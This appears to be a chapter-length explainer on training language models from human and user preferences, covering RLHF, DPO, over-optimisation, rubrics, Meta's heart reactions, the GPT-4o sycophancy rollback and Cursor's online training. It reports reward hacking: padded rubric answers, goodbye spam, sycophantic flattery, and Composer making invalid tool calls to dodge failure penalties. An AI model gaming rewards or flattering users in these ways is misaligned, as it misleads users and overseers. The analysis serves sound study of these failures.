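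DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if Bradley–Terry holds, but ordinary DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF keeps scoring the policy's own latest replies. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising texts and answering single questions. Their largest models had 6 billion weights, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the method has remained popular with researchers because it takes little compute. Kirk and colleagues used it in *PRISM-X*, along with a variant for individual users described in the section on learned parameters.

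### How small biases grow

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer replies by more than their extra content is worth. Hurried raters can introduce it, the reward model can learn it from their choices, and training can then amplify it in the policy. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a plain reply or a padded version, and raters pick the padded version 55 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores the padded version 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the padded reply's probability relative to the plain one by exp(2), or 7.4, and so gives the padded reply 88 per cent of the time.

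Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule behind this example. Ideal training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the starting model's own replies. When training pressure is weak, replies with the trait only need to score higher on average. If the starting model always or never shows the trait, training can't make it more common. The paper mainly studies agreement with users' false beliefs, covered in a later section, but the proof applies to any measurable trait, including length.

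Kirk and colleagues' experiment provides evidence for this beyond the mathematics. Models became more verbose after preference-based fine-tuning, even though the 2023 data came from models instructed to stay under 50 words. As with the PRISM ratings in the previous section, though, the extra words may not have been padding.

Length bias can lead to a more general failure called reward over-optimisation, in which a developer optimises so hard for a score that it keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Studying over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They treated the scores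 of this "gold" model as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

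reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where *a* describes how much each step helps at first and *b* how quickly the benefit runs out. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, for instance, best-of-N peaks at d = 2 and by d = 4 the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula with data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, so that its success there was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

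Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall in quality. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, then quality rises on average by half as much as the score. For quality to get worse, the errors must have a different pattern, for example because the policy has learned to produce kinds of reply that the proxy badly overrates.

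Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The policy moved less far from the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, choosing β means deciding how far to trust the reward model, and a larger β does not correct the reward model's errors.

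How far the trust should go depends on the amount of data, according to a newer study. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A developer who allows more movement than log M supports gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly: going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11 per cent.

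Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. A formula with log M instead of its square root did nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Both this study and Gao and colleagues' use a reward model's scores in place of true human preferences. Real raters are inconsistent and disagree with each other, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. They also note that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem.

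### How developers combine rewards in 2026

Developers have responded partly by relying less on a single learned score. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, they use verifiable rewards: the reply earns a point if the result matches or the tests pass. For open-ended requests they increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

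r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

A language model acting as judge gives the reply a score *s* on each criterion *c_k*, and the reward is the sum of these scores, weighted by *w_k*. A rubric for Owen's question might give 3 points for answering it correctly, 2 for explaining each step and 1 for staying under 300 words. A correct answer that explains half of its steps and runs over 300 words would get 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 points out of 6. A developer can see which criteria a reply lost points on, which is impossible with the single number from an ordinary reward model. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

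The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that the company no longer uses conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are easy to check, it uses rules and test cases. For the rest, it uses a generative reward model, a language model guided by rubrics that reasons in text about a reply before scoring it. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

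Other developers keep more of the older method. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines rules, trained reward models and generative ones, because each has a different weakness. Rules cover only criteria that someone can state explicitly. Trained reward models give steady scores and take little compute, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from StepFun, uses a generative reward model that compares each open-ended reply with a fixed reference reply. StepFun trained this model on pairs of replies with much the same loss as an ordinary reward model, so it still relies on Bradley–Terry. The reward also includes a length penalty, which, according to the report, keeps replies from growing too long.

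In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained an openly available base model with supervised fine-tuning and then seven stages of reinforcement learning. Mathematics and coding came first, followed by instruction-following, three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit the reward, with the most exploitable reward last so that the policy spent the least time training against it. The instruction-following stage used a rubric and a judge model but still came early, because the starting policy already followed instructions fairly well and had little to gain by gaming the judge.

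"Human feedback" now describes that last stage only loosely. Chang and colleagues collected no new human judgements, and used a judge model and public data instead. At DeepSeek and StepFun, people's judgements help to train a judge model, which is then used to train the policy. People still influence the result, but less directly than when Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked replies to each prompt.

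In these reports, some developers of openly described models use checks where possible and judgement for the rest. The reports don't show how the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini weigh the different rewards. There is some evidence that combining rewards is worthwhile. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

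Rubrics have not solved over-optimisation, though. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judge models given the rubric rated the policy higher after training than before, but strong judges without the rubric rated the original model higher. The gains were mostly on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness. A policy can satisfy these by adding material, and the rubric may not deduct points for the resulting clutter. Better judging did not help because the problem was what the rubric omitted.

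### What preference training improves

In early tests, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the trained model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on tests of social bias.

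InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for part of this gain. Chang and colleagues provide a cleaner and more recent measurement because they tested Rufus-Air before and after each training stage. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a baseline's, RLHF raised the win rate from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on difficult requests and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. Scores on two of three web search tests barely changed, and the third fell from 54.0 to 51.4. In this case, preference training mainly improved open-ended answers. But a judge model both supplied the training reward and judged the Arena-Hard answers, and the creative writing score was still below the 60.3 that the base model's original developer had reached with its own training.

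*PRISM-X* is the best recent source of evidence from people. Kirk and colleagues took a Llama model that Meta had already trained on preferences and trained it further by DPO on ratings pooled from many PRISM participants. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, talked to this model and others without knowing which was which. They preferred it to the version with only Meta's training. So pooled ratings from a diverse group can improve an assistant that has already had generic preference training, and the improvement lasts at least two years. It is harder to say how much of the improvement reflects better answers, because the new model was also wordier and more sycophantic.

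### How well reward models predict people

A reward model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the reply the rater chose. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues' models reached 72.4 per cent for raters whose other judgements were in the training data, and 69.6 per cent for raters whose judgements were not. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular raters, although all the raters had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

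These figures are better than they look, because people often disagree with each other. The training contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, adding realistic noise made 33.6 per cent of the labels contradict the gold score, so even a reward model that reproduced the gold scores perfectly would have matched only about 66 per cent of the labels.

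Reward models have changed a great deal since 2022, so it is less clear how often a current one agrees with people about open-ended replies. Developers can instead judge a reward model by the policy it produces. StepFun, for example, reports that one addition to its generative reward model improved the trained policy by 0.5 to 3 per cent on every benchmark. This is arguably the more relevant test, because accuracy on the starting model's replies is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual replies that a policy may find during optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the damage came only after both scores had been rising for a long time.

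### What it costs in variety

Training towards a score also narrows the range of answers, and the formula for the optimum shows why. Seven of the ten raters preferred the walk-through and three preferred the tips. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the walk-through 70 per cent of the time, matching the raters. If β is instead 0.1, the reward gap counts ten times as much and the walk-through's share rises to 99.98 per cent, so Marta would get her three tips about once in 4,800 requests.

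Real training stops short of this optimum, and there is little recent evidence on how much variety a finished assistant has lost. *GLM-5* reports that optimisation on purely model-generated replies tends to produce recognisable patterns, often verbose and formulaic, so Z.ai adds replies by skilled human writers as examples of style. The report gives this as the reason for a design choice and does not measure the loss of variety. Guan and colleagues also observe that this kind of training makes behaviour more uniform.

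Less variety is an improvement when a question has one right answer, such as the date of a tax deadline. It is a drawback when many different answers could be good, as with a story, a toast or advice before an interview. Raising β would preserve more of the starting model's range, but also more of its bad answers, because the penalty applies to every departure from the starting model.

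## Training on users' reactions in a live product

Unlike paid raters, who judge replies to other people's requests, users of a live product know what they wanted from their own. The company can also collect their reactions at almost no cost. However, users react only when they feel like it, usually see just one reply and have no guidelines to follow.

### What users' reactions measure

| Reaction | What it measures | What it misses |
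|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The user's verdict on one reply | The reason for the verdict |
| Heart or other emoji | A warm feeling about a reply | Whether the reply was accurate |
| Choice between two replies | Which one the user liked better at that moment | Whether either was any good, and how the choice looks a week later |
| Accepted suggestion | That the user wanted the text at first sight | Whether the user deletes it ten minutes later |
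| Edits | How much of the AI's work the user keeps | Faults that the user has not noticed |
| Follow-up message | A complaint, correction or thanks in the user's own words | People who gave up without replying, and whether a complaint is fair |
| Return visit | That the user came back | Which reply brought them back, and whether they are glad of it |

Silence is also hard to interpret, because users often don't react to responses they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy, like or share as depending on both what a user prefers and whether the user bothers to act on it. Suppose 90 per cent of users like a correct answer about tax, but only one in 2,000 of those gives it a heart. Suppose also that 60 per cent like a friendly goodbye, and one in 200 of those gives it a heart. The goodbye then collects almost seven times as many hearts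 per message, although fewer people like it. A reward model trained on hearts alone would favour goodbyes.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on Love reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts were most common when people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users often gave them to end a chat on a friendly note.

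The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked with retention, meaning that a new user was still active in the second week. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8 per cent higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back. The link is also weak in practice, because 10 points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the largest increase in the experiment, from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent, would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02 per cent.

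Han and colleagues turned hearts into a reward by training a classifier to predict the probability of a heart from a conversation and a reply. They used 1 million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from.

These examples came from separate conversations, whereas an ordinary reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same request. A heart may therefore reflect the reply, the user's good mood or something earlier in the chat. To test the effect of this difference, the researchers took a public set of comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair. A reward model trained on the single replies was 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But someone had judged every pair in that set, so the test does not measure the effect of users reacting to some kinds of message and ignoring others.

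The classifier scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores for ten past versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. The classifier was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3 in all three, and varied the weight of the heart classifier. In a live test, each version answered at least 1 million prompts.

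| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1 to 19 per cent.

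The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages mean little for reward scores, which have no natural zero. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions were the same for every request, raters would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56 per cent of the time. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the classifier tends to penalise refusals. Filtering these cases out of its training data hardly helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

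The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the highest heart weight overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more.

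This is reward over-optimisation with real users. It is an unusual case because frequent goodbyes are unlikely to keep people talking. Han and colleagues considered the lower weight a reasonable balance. For future work, they suggest counting the heart score only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

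OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o was a similar but much larger failure, because the company released the model to everyone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

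OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

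OpenAI was less sure why the model had become sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. It believed these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did. The account describes no experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested that reward's effect directly. OpenAI had been more definite in its first, shorter account, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

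*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that OpenAI left out. The update, which employees called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it did too much to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements can be true if the discussion took place outside that testing.

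The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from March, which employees called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### A/B tests as a reason to release

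In an A/B test, the company gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new version, so the test is good evidence about whatever the company measures. If Meta had judged its versions only by heart reactions, the most aggressively trained one would have won.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. When thumbs ratings are also part of the training reward, a good result partly confirms that training worked, and cannot show that users' ratings were a poor guide. The testers' complaint was valuable because it did not depend on those ratings.

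Averages can also hide serious effects on a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a later estimate by OpenAI that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them, too few to change the average much. A short test also doesn't show how people feel about an assistant after weeks of use. A user may enjoy each compliment and still dislike an assistant that compliments everything. This could help explain why the A/B test went well but the most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out. However, those users may simply have different tastes from the people in the test.

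OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its earlier account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. It did not commit in either account to stop training on thumbs ratings.

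### What OpenAI has done with user feedback since

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, though this is weaker evidence if OpenAI used a similar grader for the training reward. OpenAI was now also using A/B tests to measure sycophancy, a problem it had missed in April. In early tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

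OpenAI also used user signals more narrowly, to help train GPT-5's router, a program that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The training signals included when users switched models by hand, which replies they preferred and whether answers were correct.

A Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, described a longer history of training on user signals. People who had worked on GPT-4o said that OpenAI trained it on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. One person called the effect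 on daily use a "wow" bump. If the report is right, OpenAI was already training on user feedback when it added the thumbs reward in April 2025.

In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained ground, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI still uses feedback to shape its models, but none of these accounts gives the weight of that feedback in training.

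A company that replaces users' ratings with a reward of its own design still risks side effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for following ChatGPT's now-retired "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies used that personality, but they contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The metaphors also spread to replies without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples.

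### Learning from the next message

When users write back, they often explain what was wrong with the reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public collections and found that, in longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on a previous reply. Most of this feedback was negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something the reply had left out.

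Praise was rare and a worse guide. In the collection from a site where people mostly test models, much of the praise followed attempts to get round the model's safety rules, with users encouraging it to continue. A company that reinforced every reply followed by thanks would reinforce some of the replies to these attempts. Training on better replies written in response to users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

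A newer method uses the complaint without asking anyone to label it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct its reply once it has read the user's objection. They show the model the user's next message *o* together with the conversation *x* that came before the reply, and recalculate the probability of each token *y_i* in the reply it already gave:

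A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here *y_<i* stands for the tokens before *y_i*. Training makes a token more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they said yes or no only. Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.5 without the objection in the model's context and 0.05 with it. Its A_i is −2.3, so training discourages the comma and the needless words that follow it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its A_i is +0.4 and training reinforces it.

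Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, improved from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on a test of following instructions, and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also got better at following instructions but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard requests in mathematics and coding. These benchmark changes are modest, and the researchers did not ask the original users whether they preferred the results.

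The method also depends on the user being right. If someone wrongly insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that tends to agree with users will assign a lower probability to its correct answer, and training will then make that answer less likely for other users too.

### Code that users keep

Coding tools can observe what users do with the AI's work. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the feature on these decisions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

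0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying the two figures gives only about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions. If programmers had previously accepted 300 out of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept 303 out of 790, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. So the training mostly taught the model when not to make a suggestion, which a reward for accepted suggestions alone would not have done.

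A programmer may accept code at a glance and find the bug later, so acceptance is still close to a measure of liking. For Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks, Cursor also looks at what happens after the code is accepted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, updates the weights, checks the new version on its own tests and releases it. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

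A reward tied to the outcome of a task is probably safer against flattery, because a compliment does not make broken code work, but a model can still exploit it in other ways. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalise code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, which it trained on artificial tasks with automated tests as the reward.

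Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time cheating when real people are trying to get things done, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is convincing when users can see the failure, as with an agent that keeps asking questions. It is less convincing for a security hole that goes unnoticed for a year, because the edit that introduced it stays in the code and earns the same reward as a good one.

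Most conversations have no outcome that a company can log. If Owen asks for interview advice, the assistant may never learn whether he got the job, and even a job offer would be weak evidence that the advice was good. The company could ask him a month later whether the advice had helped, but many people would not reply, and the company would again have to guess what their silence meant.

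## One model for everyone, or one for each user

Even a company that read every reaction correctly would have to decide what to do when users want different things. Fine-tuning on users' pooled preferences usually favours the majority, as in the earlier example of the walk-through and the three tips.

Suppose 60 per cent of users always choose answer A and 40 per cent always choose answer B. The pooled reward model scores A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives everyone A about 98 per cent of the time, including the 40 per cent who always choose B.

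If all users must share one policy, following the majority does well on average. When 60 per cent of users prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, always giving A satisfies 60 per cent of requests, while giving A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent satisfies only 52 per cent. But the same people get the answer they don't want every time, and most people are in a minority about something. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If each of these preferences splits 60 to 40 independently, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22 per cent of users.

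### Pooled training as a vote

With three or more answers, a reward model may not give its top score to the one that most people like best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

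Take three answers. If 60 per cent of raters rank them A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, the votes come out like this:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority likes A best. If the company had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends on which other answers the raters saw.

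It also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop below 60 per cent and A would win. Paid raters have little to gain from lying, but organised users of a live product might benefit.

Pooling raters' preferences is harmless if their differences are like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by how much people value them on average. The ranking can go wrong when a few people care a lot about one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but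 poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

Giving raters different instructions can cause the same problem. In one public dataset, some raters judged which reply was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules. A reward model trained on both sets of judgements scored the unsafe reply higher for 25 per cent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply and judged replies by the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13 per cent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. A developer can therefore detect some disagreement and allow for it without knowing who disagreed.

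### How strength of preference gets lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit pooling can lose. They define distortion as the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case. Utility here means how much a user values an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume unlimited data and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with a shared *k* for how reliably people pick what they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

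Suppose *k* is 5, 19 per cent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 81 per cent value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority picks A 99 per cent of the time, and the majority picks B 62 per cent of the time. B wins 50.5 per cent of all comparisons, so a policy trained without a KL penalty would always give B, for an average utility of 0.08. Always giving A would have achieved 0.19. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 12), because no one can pick an answer more than 100 per cent of the time.

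If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 when *k* is 5. One method that reaches this limit is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote. RLHF and DPO have a worst case somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4 when the policy is free to move as far as it likes from the starting model. When it isn't, their worst case can grow exponentially with *k*. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example in which raters mostly judged a reply that the starting model almost never gives.

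The researchers constructed these worst cases, which don't measure how much utility ChatGPT's users lose. The calculation also relies on one person's 0.1 meaning the same as another's. A company that wanted to respect strength of preference would have to measure it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### How much people differ

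None of this matters much if people mostly want the same thing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test of whether they do. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday requests such as writing help and travel tips. For each request, people chose among a balanced reply, two replies reflecting opposite values, and one that a Llama model wrote by default. Most requests tested one of two contrasts that researchers use to compare cultures, either traditional against secular values or economic and physical security against self-expression.

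In every country, people's average choices clustered around "balanced", but a substantial share leaned in each direction. The 21 language models in the study varied much less than people did. In English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The study probably shows more disagreement than ordinary chats would, because the researchers selected replies that differed in values.

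This uniformity also limits what models can learn from training, since raters can choose only from the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from one model, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no traditional reply or no security-minded one. Fine-tuning on such sets barely moved a model towards those values, and adding replies from 21 models hardly helped. When they instead asked one model to write four replies that represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models' win rates against the originals rose from close to chance to between 70 and 90 per cent. A judge model made the choices in these experiments. For Community Alignment, the public dataset that followed, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons between replies generated in this way.

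*PLURAL* (2026) addresses the shortage of data by having a language model turn people's answers to values surveys into requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. This is much cheaper, but the people surveyed never saw the replies they are assumed to prefer.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) instead examines what the 1,500 people surveyed for PRISM wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of answers, and no other value came up in more than 23 per cent. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular facts. Nine per cent asked for a humanlike AI and 5 per cent rejected one. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a value may still want it. Two people coding the same answers also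 agreed only moderately.

### The argument for tailoring

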